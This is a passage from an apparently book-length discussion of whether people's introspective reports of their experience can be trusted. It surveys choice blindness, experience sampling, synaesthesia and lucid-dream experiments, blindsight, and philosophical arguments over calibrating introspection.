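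Barz doubts that containment is enough to make the judgment true. He imagines someone who looks at a tomato and attends to the shape in her visual experience. Without noticing, she smooths out its irregularities, so the concept she forms is of a perfect circle. Her thought is false because it contains an experience of an irregular shape, which she classifies as an experience of a circle. Chalmers can answer that this is not a direct phenomenal belief, because by his definition the content of such a belief has to match the experience. This answer protects the thesis, but the woman can't tell that her belief falls outside it. Chalmers admits that people can be wrong about whether they are having a direct phenomenal belief. He compares these beliefs to true mathematical beliefs, none of which could have been false, but the comparison is little help to someone who can't tell the true beliefs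 from the false ones.

Barz grants that a judgment may be infallible if it picks out a particular experience without classifying it. But he thinks this is only because making the judgment makes it true, as with "I am thinking now", and not because people have special contact with their experiences. Chalmers denies that the beliefs he calls direct are trivial. He argues that a scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room and sees red for the first time can rule out many ways her experience might have been, whereas "I am here" rules out almost nothing.

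Even if Chalmers is right, the guarantee does little to help Ruth when she wonders about the pills. To use her experience as evidence, she has to know how often a contaminated pill produces experiences of that kind, and the records she could consult are about tingling. She therefore has to judge that *this* is tingling, and she can get that wrong. She also can't pass on the judgment that can't be wrong because, as Chalmers accepts, no public word expresses it. She can only tell the doctor that she feels "tingling".

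## How accurate are people's reports of their experience?

Ruth's report of tingling fingers was good evidence about the pills only if she rarely mistakes some other feeling for tingling. The figure of one mistake in a hundred was invented. Real error rates are hard to find, partly because people make very different kinds of reports about their own minds. If Ruth says she bought her coat for its colour, she is making a claim about causes. If she says she usually dreams in colour, she is making a claim about a habit and relying on memory. Unlike either of these claims, "I see a green square" describes what she is experiencing as she speaks. The most famous evidence that people misreport their own minds concerns claims about causes.

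### Why did you choose that one?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. All four pairs were identical. From left to right, the pairs were chosen by 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of people, according to *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*. If position made no difference, results this uneven would occur in only about one survey in 70. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

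In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent. Pairs like this doubled the frequency of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 per cent. The students still remembered the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason for their answer. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people do not observe what causes their judgments, but pick a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. The best support for this comes from an experiment in which students read a passage by John Updike about a drunken mother who accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the story, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had made the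 story more moving. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same thing, so those who had read it were no better at judging its effect than those who were guessing.

These experiments show that people can be wrong about causes, but they don't measure how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson say they deliberately looked for situations in which people would make mistakes, although their own predictions about what would influence people were usually wrong too. The stocking survey also doesn't show which people were mistaken. If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen the rightmost pair, so perhaps 8 of the 21 who chose it did so because of its position. The others may have been right to deny that position influenced them.

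It is also unclear how position affected those eight. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers looked from left to right and put off deciding until they had seen more. If so, a woman who said that the last pair felt better than the others may have described her comparison correctly without knowing why that pair felt better. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly defends introspection, arguing that critics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. This defence succeeds if the woman claimed only to know how the stockings felt to her, but not if she insisted that position had nothing to do with her choice.

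People's reports are more accurate when they are asked about things they were considering. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. The homes differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards people said how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared their answers with the weights that best explained their choices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. When people chose between films, it was 0.57.

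About half the people in the home studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages for everyone else were still 0.75 and 0.82. Other participants saw all of someone's choices and earned money for estimating that person's weights accurately. They did worse than the choosers themselves, so the choosers probably weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. The choosers were less accurate about whether they had used particular shortcuts to decide.

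People seem to know fairly well how much weight they gave to things they were thinking about, such as the size of a home they might rent, but to know little about influences that never occurred to them, such as the position of a pair of stockings they were considering buying.

None of this counts against Ruth's report of her green square. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can know private facts, including what their current sensations are, "with near certainty". They think this is one reason people wrongly believe they can also observe the causes of their judgments.

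### The wrong photograph

The stocking survey couldn't show which shoppers were mistaken, so Johansson, Hall and colleagues devised an experiment that could identify individual mistakes, described in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

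People noticed at once that their chosen photograph had been switched in only 46 of 354 trials (13 per cent). Even counting everyone who mentioned it later, people noticed at most 26 per cent of the switches. They noticed no more often when the two faces were dissimilar. People explained the choices they hadn't made as confidently, and in as much detail, as the ones they had. Some gave reasons that could not have been their original ones, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others mentioned the smile of the woman they had chosen while holding a photograph of a solemn one. *This is the person you selected* (2014) reports that when the researchers described the trick to people and asked whether they would have noticed it, the vast majority were confident that they would.

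Johansson and his colleagues called the effect choice blindness. If the participants really failed to notice the switch, it shows that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made. But nobody had told them to point out mistakes, so they might have noticed without saying so.

Researchers in Tübingen tested this possibility with a computerised version, described in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). They showed people 30 pairs of pictures, switched the chosen picture eight times, and measured people's pupils, which tend to widen with surprise. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and pointed out 56 per cent of the switches at once. In the second, 23 people chose between faces and pointed out 60 per cent. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked people to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

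In the experiment with colour photographs, people later picked out 83 per cent of the switches they hadn't mentioned, and wrongly picked only about 3 per cent of the other pairs. Of the ten people who had mentioned none of the switches, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

With faces, people picked out only 29 per cent of the unmentioned switches, and wrongly picked 9 per cent of the other pairs. But faces are hard to remember, and people later picked out only 53 per cent of the switches they had pointed out aloud. Suppose that people had silently noticed a share x of the unmentioned switches and remembered these as well as the ones they had mentioned. Then

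53x + 9(1 − x) = 29,

so x is about 0.45. By this rough estimate, people had noticed nearly half of the switches that they seemed to miss.

In both experiments, people's pupils widened after switches they didn't mention and after those they did. This fits the idea that people had noticed the unmentioned switches, though pupils could also widen without any awareness of a mismatch. Another team found a similar widening in 2023 and attributed it to mental effort.

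People's opinion of the experimenter also affects whether they report a switch. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, staged a computer failure halfway through a session and had an actor repair it. Of the people who saw him behave competently, 11 per cent reported the next switch, compared with 44 per cent of those who saw him fumble and say he lacked the skills for the job. The difference had mostly disappeared by the last switch, four trials later. In two further experiments, one of them with 442 people online, hints that the researchers were incompetent also made people more likely to report the first switch, though they still reported fewer than half of the switches.

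The Tübingen researchers conclude that people are much less blind to their choices than the 2005 experiment suggested. This is convincing for computerised versions of the experiment but less clear for the original, where the photographs changed in a person's hand and doubting the experimenter meant doubting what one saw. The new results also raise a different problem for relying on reports, because a person who noticed the switch and invented a reason to be polite gave a false report even though he knew what he had chosen.

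### Dreaming in black and white

Memory causes even more trouble when people describe what their experience is usually like. In 1942 the psychologist Warren Middleton asked 277 American students how often they saw colours in their dreams, and 71 per cent answered "rarely" or "never". When Eric Schwitzgebel put the same question to 124 students about sixty years later, only 18 per cent gave those answers.

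It seems more likely that at least one group was badly wrong about its own dreams than that dreams changed. In 1942 most films and photographs were black and white, and the students may have assumed that their dreams were too. Today's students may be making the opposite mistake because they are used to colour films. If dreams often have no definite colour, just as scenes in a novel often don't, both groups are wrong.

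Schwitzgebel also argues that people have false beliefs about their vision. Most people, he says, think they clearly see a wide area around the point they are looking at, with sharp shapes and colours. He borrows a test from Daniel Dennett in which a person looks at something straight ahead, holds a playing card they haven't seen at arm's length to one side, and slowly brings it towards the centre. Most people are astonished at how close to the centre the card has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen.

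The philosopher Tim Bayne accepts that the test refutes a common belief about vision, but points out that the belief is about how things usually look, and that people have formed it over the years without checking. People holding the card all say that it looks blurred, which is how they discover their mistake. So the test relies on reports of present experience to correct a general belief, and it would prove nothing if those reports were worthless too.

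### Uncertain about the present

Schwitzgebel doubts many reports of present experience too. In a 2008 article he asks readers to describe whatever emotion they are feeling, including whether it is located in the body and whether it involves images or thoughts. He says he can't answer such questions nearly as confidently as he can describe the shape and colour of his desk. In an earlier paper he asks readers to picture the front of their house. He then asks whether they can keep the chimney vividly in mind while they picture the door, whether the image fades towards its edges, and, if it does, whether the colours go before the shapes.

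Most people hesitate over these questions, even though they are having the image as they answer. Schwitzgebel also points out that people disagree about their experience. Some philosophers say that thinking has a distinctive feel, while others find only inner speech, images and bodily sensations, much as researchers at Würzburg and Cornell disagreed a century earlier. He concludes that introspection is widely misleading.

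He concedes that some features of visual experience are "so obvious it would be difficult to go wrong about ...". One of these is presumably that Ruth sees something green near the centre of her view. It is harder to tell whether its edge is sharp or blurred, and it may be harder still to tell whether it seems to lie on the wall or float in front of it.

Bayne and Maja Spener replied in 2010 that Schwitzgebel can't justifiably generalise from the hard cases of introspection if there are also easy ones. He had complained that defenders of introspection bias the debate by discussing only easy cases, but concentrating on hard cases biases it too. Both sides need to explain why some questions are hard.

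Bayne suggests that somebody who can't say whether she is bored, anxious or irritated may be experiencing a mixture of all three that ordinary words don't distinguish. Her hesitation would then not be a failure of introspection, just as hesitating over the name of a colour between blue and green isn't a failure of eyesight. On mental images, he follows the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who thinks they change constantly depending on what a person is imagining them for. If you picture your house as a buyer would and then as a postman would, you get different images, and there may be no stable one to describe.

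These are plausible reasons for people's hesitation, but they don't make their answers much more reliable. If a mental image changes whenever the person imagining it considers a new question about it, a psychologist still can't find out by asking what it was like beforehand. And someone who uses the wrong emotion word has still given a misleading report, even if no better word exists.

Bayne and Spener also argue that people's abilities can support their reports. Ruth can read the card when she says it looks clear, but not when she says it looks blurred. If a mismatch between what people report and what they can do would count against the reports, a match should count in their favour, and matches are very common. This argument is strong for reports of ordinary seeing and hearing, but weaker for reports of experiences that don't come with an obvious ability.

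Psychologists expected people who remembered a picture vividly to remember more of it accurately, but found no clear relation, and many concluded that reports of vividness were unreliable. Jack and Roepstorff point out that the reports may be accurate and the expectation wrong, since a vivid memory need not be correct. In a 2002 experiment that Jack worked on, people rated how vividly they saw pictures that were hard to make out. Electrical activity over the visual part of the brain varied with their ratings even when they misidentified the picture. This is some evidence that the ratings reflected something real, but it doesn't show that the activity was the vividness people were reporting.

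### A beeper and a notebook

If people are worst at generalising about themselves and at answering theoretical questions, it makes sense to ask them about particular moments. Since the 1970s Russell Hurlburt has developed a method for doing this, Descriptive Experience Sampling. The subject carries a beeper that sounds at random times during an ordinary day, and at each beep she notes what she was experiencing in the last moment before it. Within a day or so, an interviewer questions her about each of the half-dozen moments. She then repeats this, and her descriptions usually improve over several days as she learns what the interviewer is asking for.

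People's reports of single moments, collected when a beeper goes off, differ a great deal from what they say about themselves in general. In 2022 Hurlburt and his colleagues compared the two methods for inner speech, mental images and similar experiences, and found that questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as beeper samples. The difference doesn't by itself show which method is right, but filling in a questionnaire requires people to remember and average thousands of moments, rather than remember just one.

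In their 2007 book, Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel call the woman they interviewed Melanie. *Grounding the science of inner experience in the apprehension of phenomena* (Hurlburt and Stuart, 2014) reproduces one of her samples, in which she was walking to her car. She was dimly aware of its big black shape, without details. She felt "foggy", unable to think at her usual speed, and worried, with a heaviness around her brow. At the same time, she was observing her own fogginess.

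Hurlburt thinks that reports like this are substantially accurate when the interviewer is careful. He asks open questions, doesn't assume that there was any image, thought or feeling to report, and treats the first day or two mainly as practice. Schwitzgebel agreed that people's generalisations about themselves deserve little trust, but he remained much more doubtful about Melanie's details. She had to remember a moment, find words for it, and discuss it with two interested men the next day. At any of these stages she could have filled a gap with what she thought her experience must have been like. She also reported observing her own fogginess, which may be normal for her or an effect of carrying a device that reminded her to observe herself.

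Practice with an interviewer could also teach people to describe what the interviewer expects, as practice at Cornell may have done. Hurlburt's best answer is that his subjects' reports vary, whereas they should sound more alike if the interviews had simply taught them a theory. According to Hurlburt and Stuart, some people report paying attention to a bodily or other sensation at nearly every beep, and people distinguish between speaking silently to themselves and hearing their own inner voice as if from a recording. In a 2008 study by Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt, about a fifth of students' samples included thoughts without words or images.

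The variety in people's reports shows that they aren't all repeating one description, but they may still have learned the categories from interviewers. A subject who is asked whether she was speaking or hearing the words, for example, may start to sort her memories that way. In 2002 Hurlburt and Heavey found that two interviewers who independently rated the same moments mostly agreed about what kinds of experience those moments contained. This is a good sign that the interviewers use their categories consistently. But both relied on the same person's memory, so if she misremembered a moment, they could agree and still be wrong.

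### A guided interview

Claire Petitmengin, who studied with Francisco Varela, uses a different kind of interview, which focuses on one past event. The interviewer helps the person relive it by asking where she was and what she did first, and keeps bringing her back from general opinions to what happened. The interviewer avoids asking "why" because that invites people to theorize.

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the choice blindness experiment with the switched photographs. For some of the choices, an expert guided people in describing how they had chosen. Petitmengin and her colleagues report that people detected 80 per cent of the switches with this help. Marchant and colleagues recount that people in the rerun detected about 33 per cent without it. Petitmengin and her colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware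 of how they make decisions but can become aware of it with the right mental effort.

The improvement is large, but it isn't clear what improved. A person can notice a switch by remembering which face she chose, without knowing why she chose it. Spending several minutes recalling the moment of choosing probably helps her remember the face, and it gives her longer to realise that something is wrong. She may also feel freer to say so, which the Tübingen results suggest matters. The experiment shows that good questioning can stop people from explaining a choice they never made, but not that the reasons they give for their real choices are the true ones, since nobody knew what the true reasons were.

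The interviewer may also influence what people report. Guiding someone to describe her choice step by step presupposes that it had steps, and a cooperative person may supply them even if she decided all at once. This doesn't explain how people caught the switches, but it could explain part of what they said about their choices. Researchers could test for this influence by having interviewers with different theories of decision-making question people about the same kind of choice, then comparing the reports.

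### Ready or not

When Varela proposed neurophenomenology in 1996, he wanted researchers to use trained subjects' descriptions of their experience to help interpret their brain recordings, and vice versa. He thought people miss much of their own experience until they are trained.

The best-known experiment of this kind is the 2002 study by Antoine Lutz, Varela and their colleagues, which Piccinini criticised for not saying how people sorted the subjects' descriptions. Four people, who had practised the task many times, looked at a pattern of dots and pressed a button as soon as they saw a three-dimensional shape appear in it. After each trial they described what had been going on in their minds, and the researchers asked open questions until each person had settled on a stable set of descriptions. People said they had been steadily ready for the shape on some trials, ready but distracted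 on others, and caught unprepared on others.

The researchers then recorded electrical activity from people's scalps during the task and sorted the trials by these descriptions. They looked for synchrony, in which electrical rhythms at different places keep in step. Before the shape appeared, the patterns of synchrony at the front of the head varied with how ready the person later said they had been. Each person's patterns remained stable across several recordings. How ready people had been also affected how fast they responded. If the researchers had averaged all the trials together, as most laboratories did, they would have treated these differences as noise.

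The recordings partly address the worry that training teaches people a theory about their experience. Lutz and his colleagues could have taught people the words "ready" and "unprepared", but not which trials to use them for, because nobody could see the recordings while people were describing their experience. People's choice of words must therefore have depended on some difference between the trials.

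But the recordings might not have shown the difference that people were describing. People gave their reports after pressing the button, so someone who noticed that she had been slow might have concluded that she couldn't have been ready. A lapse in attention could have affected both the rhythms and her speed, so her report would match the recordings even if she had inferred it from her speed. Comparing trials on which she responded equally fast would help. If "ready" and "unprepared" still went with different rhythms, she must have based her reports on something besides her speed.

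The recordings support a distinction between being more and less prepared, which most people could probably make without training. They give much less support to people's finer descriptions of their readiness, which the training was meant to elicit.

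## Can a report be checked when only one person can look?

Lutz and his colleagues found brain rhythms that accompanied reports of being "ready", but they had not known beforehand which rhythms to expect. Psychologists can test a report more rigorously when it implies something surprising that other people can observe, such as an unusual skill. Such tests persuaded many researchers to take seriously reports of letters that look coloured and of dreams in which the sleeper knows she is dreaming.

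### Triangles made of 2s

The simplest way to check the colours a synaesthete reports is to ask her about them twice. Rothen and Meier (2009), in *Do Synesthetes Have a General Advantage in Visual Search and Episodic Memory?*, had 13 synaesthetes and 13 non-synaesthetes choose a colour for each character from a palette of 144, and again two or three weeks later. The synaesthetes' two sets of hues correlated at 0.94 and the non-synaesthetes' at 0.21. The synaesthetes were clearly not making up colours on the spot. But someone who had learned the alphabet from coloured fridge magnets might do as well from memory, without seeing any colours.

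Ramachandran and Hubbard (2003) argue that their test with 2s hidden among 5s rules out the idea that synaesthetes are only remembering the colours of childhood fridge magnets. In angular type, both digits consist of three horizontal and two vertical lines, so most people take several seconds to find a triangle made of 2s. In the 2001 experiment, two synaesthetes and 40 other people saw similar displays for one second each and said which of four shapes was there. The researchers chose characters for each synaesthete so that the shape and its background evoked contrasting colours, such as red and green. The synaesthetes were right 81 per cent of the time and the others 59 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so if people guessed whenever they missed the shape, the synaesthetes found it in about 75 per cent of the trials and the others in about 45.

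Ramachandran and Hubbard concluded that synaesthesia is genuine, because people who were pretending could hardly do better than everybody else, and that its colours are sensory, not remembered. Later experiments gave mixed results. Hubbard and colleagues tested six synaesthetes, and five did better than the people they were compared with, but the synaesthetes did worse than people who saw the characters printed in real colours. Two other teams used similar searches and found no advantage, one comparing 14 synaesthetes with 14 other people and the other comparing seven with seven. Rothen and Meier's 13 synaesthetes did slightly better than their 13 counterparts, but the difference could have been due to chance, and three people accounted for most of it. Rothen and Meier say that if they had tested only those three, they would have concluded that synaesthesia helps.

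Small studies may also have missed a real but modest effect. *Can grapheme-color synesthesia be induced by hypnosis?* counts a larger 2010 replication by Jamie Ward and colleagues as partial support for the 2001 result. The 36 synaesthetes they tested did better than other people, but many reported seeing no colours during the task, and those who saw some typically saw them on about a third of the characters. So a synaesthete can fail the triangle test without having misreported anything, since a colour that hasn't appeared within a second can't help her.

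The test therefore supports the reports of some synaesthetes, but it can't identify impostors. It also provides little evidence about how the colours look. According to *The role of conceptual knowledge in understanding synaesthesia*, synaesthetes sometimes say their colours are as conspicuous as real ones, but objective tests generally show a difference between the two.

The volunteers' expectations may also have affected the results. Ramachandran and Hubbard had reported that two synaesthetes could identify a digit at the edge of vision, crowded by other digits, more easily when it evoked a different colour. *Synaesthetic colours do not camouflage form in visual search* argues that this is hard to explain, because the brain would have to recognise the digit before it could supply the colour. The paper suggests that if nobody can repeat the result, it becomes more likely that the two synaesthetes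 were responding to their own and the experimenters' expectations. Bodily reactions are harder to produce on request. Rothen and Meier had earlier paired a colour with a startling noise until people's skin reacted to the colour alone. Black characters that evoked the colour for synaesthetes then produced the same reaction in them, but not in other people.

### Answers from a sleeper

People who wake from a lucid dream say they knew during the dream that they were dreaming. A sceptic could reply that they had briefly woken up or added the thought afterwards. In 1959 the philosopher Norman Malcolm argued that it makes no sense to say that somebody makes judgments while sound asleep.

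During REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, most of the body's muscles are paralysed, but the eyes can move. In 1975 the British psychologist Keith Hearne used this to get a message from a sleeping volunteer, Alan Worsley. They had agreed that Worsley would move his eyes left and right a set number of times once he realised he was dreaming. The signal appeared while the other recordings showed REM sleep. Stephen LaBerge did the same in California a few years later, without knowing of Hearne's work.

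In 2021, Karen Konkoly and her colleagues tested whether sleepers could answer questions. Laboratories in the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands tested 36 people who had practised replying with eye or facial movements. When a sleeper showed signs of a lucid dream, the experimenters asked a simple sum or a yes-or-no question, using speech, flashes of light or touch. One American, asked for 8 minus 6, moved his eyes left and right twice to answer 2.

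The teams asked questions 158 times during lucid dreams that a sleeper had signalled. They got 29 correct answers, 5 wrong ones, 28 that they could not interpret and no answer the other 96 times. Of the 34 clear answers, 85 per cent were right. Tossing a coin to answer 34 yes-or-no questions would do that well about once in 50,000 tries, and guessing the answer to a sum is harder. The 28 unclear answers weaken the result a little, because somebody had to decide which movements counted as an answer.

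These experiments confirm that a person in REM sleep can understand a question, remember instructions from the evening before and work out a reply. That is very hard to reconcile with Malcolm's argument. But the dreamer's "2" doesn't show what she was dreaming. Some sleepers said afterwards that the question had come from outside the dream and others that it had come from something in it, such as a radio, but the correct answer would be the same either way.

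In 2018, LaBerge and two colleagues tested one feature of the dream itself. People's eyes follow a moving object smoothly, but when they only imagine the object, their eyes move in small jumps. When lucid dreamers traced circles with a thumb in their dreams and watched it, their eyes moved smoothly. In this respect, watching a dreamed thumb is more like seeing than imagining, which is what dreamers tend to say. Nobody has found a similar test for whether the thumb had any colour.

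### When the patient says she sees nothing

In the cases so far, the tests mostly supported the reports. Blindsight is a harder case because patients' reports conflict with their behaviour. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and others asked such patients to guess where a light was, or which of two shapes was present, in the blind area. Some guessed far better than chance and were surprised to hear it.

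*Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (Mckilliam, 2025) quotes both sides of the dispute over blindsight. Richard Brown, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux take it as evidence of "powerful forms of unconscious processing". Ian Phillips thinks patients have "degraded but nonetheless conscious vision" and fail to acknowledge it.

Caution alone could produce much of the pattern. Suppose a patient's sensitivity, the d′ that psychophysicists calculate from hits and false alarms, is 1, which is poor but real. Suppose also that she says "yes, I saw a light" so reluctantly that she says it on only one in a thousand trials without a light. By the standard formula she will say it on fewer than 2 per cent of the trials with a light. If the experimenter instead shows her two moments, one with a light and one without, and makes her choose, her caution no longer matters. Her share of correct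 choices will be

Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76,

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a share of the bell curve. She denies nearly every light and still picks the right moment three times out of four.

In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested whether caution was enough to explain the results of a patient, GY. Sighted people looking at very faint patterns were about equally sensitive whether they answered yes or no or chose which of two moments contained the pattern, but GY was more sensitive when he had to choose. This counts against Phillips, but not decisively, because a patient whose caution varied from trial to trial would also seem less sensitive when answering yes or no.

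Neither side can settle the matter by observing GY's experience. Psychologists who hide a word behind a mask have the same difficulty, but their subjects can at least see the word once the mask is removed. For a patient with a blind area, like GY, moving the light into clear view takes it out of that area.

### The case against calibration

To calibrate a measuring procedure is to find its errors and correct them. The philosopher Matthias Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, distinguishes two ways of doing this. Scientists can compare the procedure with another one that measures the same thing, or they can build a model of how the procedure works and calculate what it ought to produce. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argued in 2012 and again in 2019 that neither will work for introspection:

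1. To calibrate introspection by comparison, scientists need another way to find out what people experience.
2. Introspection is the only way to find out what people experience.
3. So scientists can't calibrate introspection by comparison.
4. Introspection is too complicated, and varies too much between tasks and people, for scientists to model it.
5. So scientists can't calibrate introspection at all.

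Line 4 draws on Eric Schwitzgebel, who described introspection as "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti" because memory, expectation, outward perception and much else feed into it. In one of Irvine's examples, people may call the same triangle clear if they only have to say whether something was there, and unclear if they have to tell it from a square. A rating of "unclear" then depends partly on the task, and the scale has no fixed point, like the freezing point of water on a thermometer, from which everyone's ratings can start.

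Irvine has a further argument for her view, which she calls "dark pessimism". Suppose psychologists do compare introspection with behaviour or brain activity. If a report fits the other evidence, they accept it, but they already knew the answer. If it doesn't fit, they throw it out. Either way, the report hasn't helped them choose between theories of consciousness.

This argument is too hasty about reports that agree with other evidence, because they still add to it. When a second patient independently reported tingling fingers, the doctor was right to become more confident that the pills were contaminated, although he already had Ruth's report. Irvine is more convincing about cases where psychologists decide in advance to ignore every report that disagrees. The reports they keep then contribute nothing, like a witness whom the court hears only when she agrees with the others.

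### Binoculars and pizza

Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, takes the problem seriously but thinks everyday life already provides a check. A birdwatcher turns the wheel on her binoculars until the bird stops looking fuzzy. She has to judge how things look to her, and if she judged badly, she would end up with a blurred view. Someone choosing between a large and a small pizza gauges how hungry he feels, and learns from the leftovers whether he was right. Spener proposes that we can reasonably treat introspective judgments as knowledge when doing so helps explain what people can do.

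Her check also shows roughly how precisely people can judge their hunger. Most of us order within a few bites of the right amount, so we can tell very hungry from moderately hungry but not one exact level of hunger from the next. The birdwatcher's success doesn't support her opinion about how much of her view looks sharp, because she can focus the lenses without knowing that.

Spener's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks introspection never gets feedback, though it works best for judgments people were already confident about. Blindsight also shows that the argument is incomplete. GY, who has blindsight, can guess where a light is, but it is disputed whether he has any experience that explains this ability. Spener can reply that a birdwatcher focusing binoculars knows the bird looks fuzzy and uses that knowledge, while GY says he uses nothing, but this reply relies on what the two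 of them say.

In the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, Spener argues that the charge of unreliability covers several separate problems, each of which psychologists can study by experiment. This seems right about Irvine's triangles. If the wording of a question changes the answers, an experimenter can vary the wording and measure how much they change.

### Two hands in a bucket

Michel thinks that line 1 wrongly assumes the other way of finding out must already be accurate. He draws on Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. The earliest instruments, thermoscopes, showed only whether one thing was hotter than another. People trusted them at first because the liquid generally rose in things that felt hot and fell in things that felt cold. They knew that touch was unreliable, but they had no other way to check the instruments.

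Yet people came to trust the thermoscope more than touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but it can't be both. A thermoscope avoids this mistake because it gives a single reading, and its readings match touch where there is no reason to doubt touch.

Michel makes a similar argument about experience. One principle is that the better people can detect and use information about something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it. If a large, clear picture of a squirrel appears every few seconds and someone presses a key each time, her d′ is a good sign that she sees the squirrels, and a much better sign than an unrelated measure such as fingernail growth. Another principle is that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. Both principles have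 exceptions. If a way of collecting reports agrees with d′ in easy cases, there is some reason to trust it. In cases such as blindsight, where d′ and the reports conflict, Michel thinks the reports are probably the better guide.

Michel is right in general that a procedure with known faults can still expose faults in another, provided they go wrong in different places. His treatment of blindsight is less convincing. Anyone who sides with Phillips can say that here the patient's report conflicts with a sound principle, that people who respond well to a light are probably conscious of it. Michel gives no reason for preferring the principle about reports in this case.

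### Betting on an answer

Against line 4, Michel points out that researchers don't have to model everything that influences introspection, only the errors that push most people in the same direction. If a subject occasionally presses the wrong key, the errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of trials. If some subjects are cautious and others bold, averaging over a group removes much of the difference, just as averaging measurements from several slightly faulty rulers reduces the error.

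His example is an experiment that Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan published in 2010. A string of letters flashed on a screen, followed immediately by a mask, and people said whether it was a word. They then bet either £5 or 50p that they were right. Researchers had proposed bets as a measure of consciousness because people who saw the letters clearly should be willing to risk more. But most people dislike losing money more than they like winning it, so they may bet low even when they have seen something.

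Suppose a person is right with probability p and minds a loss L times as much as she enjoys an equal gain. The large bet is worth more to her than the small one only if

p > L/(1 + L).

If losses and gains matter equally to a subject, she should bet high whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure. If losses matter twice as much, she needs to be 67 per cent sure. Someone who is 60 per cent sure will then bet low, and a psychologist may wrongly conclude that she saw nothing.

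Fleming and Dolan worked out how an ideal bettor and a loss-averse one would behave at each level of accuracy. The real bets closely followed the loss-averse pattern, and the researchers could estimate how strongly each person disliked losing. Other researchers then designed bets in which nobody could lose.

In 2007 Navindra Persaud and colleagues had GY, a man with blindsight, bet on his guesses about stimuli in his blind area. He guessed correctly about 70 per cent of the time but bet high on only about half of his correct guesses. Persaud's team took this as a sign that he was unaware of the stimuli, but a man who hated losing might have bet the same way even if he had seen them faintly.

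The experiment refutes the claim that introspective reports are too complicated to model at all, since researchers found a bias, measured it and changed the design to remove it. But the model only covers how people's bets relate to their confidence. It doesn't cover how their confidence relates to what they experience, which the two sides disagree about in GY's case.

### Whose word counts?

Mckilliam agrees with Michel's conclusion but thinks that two worries survive his argument. One is that the use of d′ depends on introspection. Researchers treat d′ as a sign of consciousness because, in their own experience, being able to respond to things goes together with being conscious of them. Morten Overgaard and Kristian Sandberg argue that a measure justified by reports can't be more precise than those reports. In the story of the bucket, the two hands contradict each other, so the thermometer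 isn't needed to discredit them, whereas GY consistently reports that he sees nothing.

The other worry is that any choice between conflicting measures will be arbitrary. Mckilliam borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock. If Smith says it is raining and Jones, who is equally reliable, says it isn't, you should believe neither until you know more. Irvine thinks psychologists should be similarly neutral about blindsight. In practice, whether they believe the patients tends to depend on which theory of consciousness they already favored.

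The choice between a report and outside evidence isn't always arbitrary. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual areas of the brain, but they insist that they can see, and they describe surroundings that aren't there. Nobody suggests staying neutral about whether they can see. Michael Pauen explains in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege* (2023) that outside evidence can outweigh a report because it often comes from several sources. In Anton syndrome, the scans, the patient's collisions with furniture and her wrong descriptions all indicate that she is blind.

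Mckilliam answers both worries by looking for the best explanation twice. He changes the bucket story to remove the contradiction between hands. You put a hand in one bucket and the water feels cold, then put the same hand in another and the water feels much warmer, but the thermometer gives the same reading for both. Your sensations are consistent with each other, since two buckets can differ in temperature. First you ask why touch and thermometer have agreed so often in the past, and the best explanation is that both respond to temperature. Then you ask why they disagree now. If nobody can find anything wrong with the thermometer, the best explanation is that your sense of touch was wrong.

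Overgaard and Sandberg's claim about precision also fails for ordinary random errors. If each touch is typically wrong by 3 degrees and people calibrate a thermometer against 10,000 touches, the typical error in the average is 3/√10,000, or 0.03 degrees. People can then use the thermometer to correct any single touch, even though they calibrated it by touch. But if everyone's hands made water seem 2 degrees too warm, the thermometer would also read 2 degrees too high, and more touches wouldn't reveal the error.

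### People without mental images

Mckilliam tests his method on mental imagery, a subject that helped divide the laboratories at Cornell and Würzburg. When he imagines his house, he has something like a faint visual experience. People with aphantasia say they have none. Psychologists usually measure the difference with a 16-item questionnaire, in which people imagine things such as a sunrise and rate the vividness of each image from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). Totals run from 16 to 80, and people with aphantasia typically score below 20.

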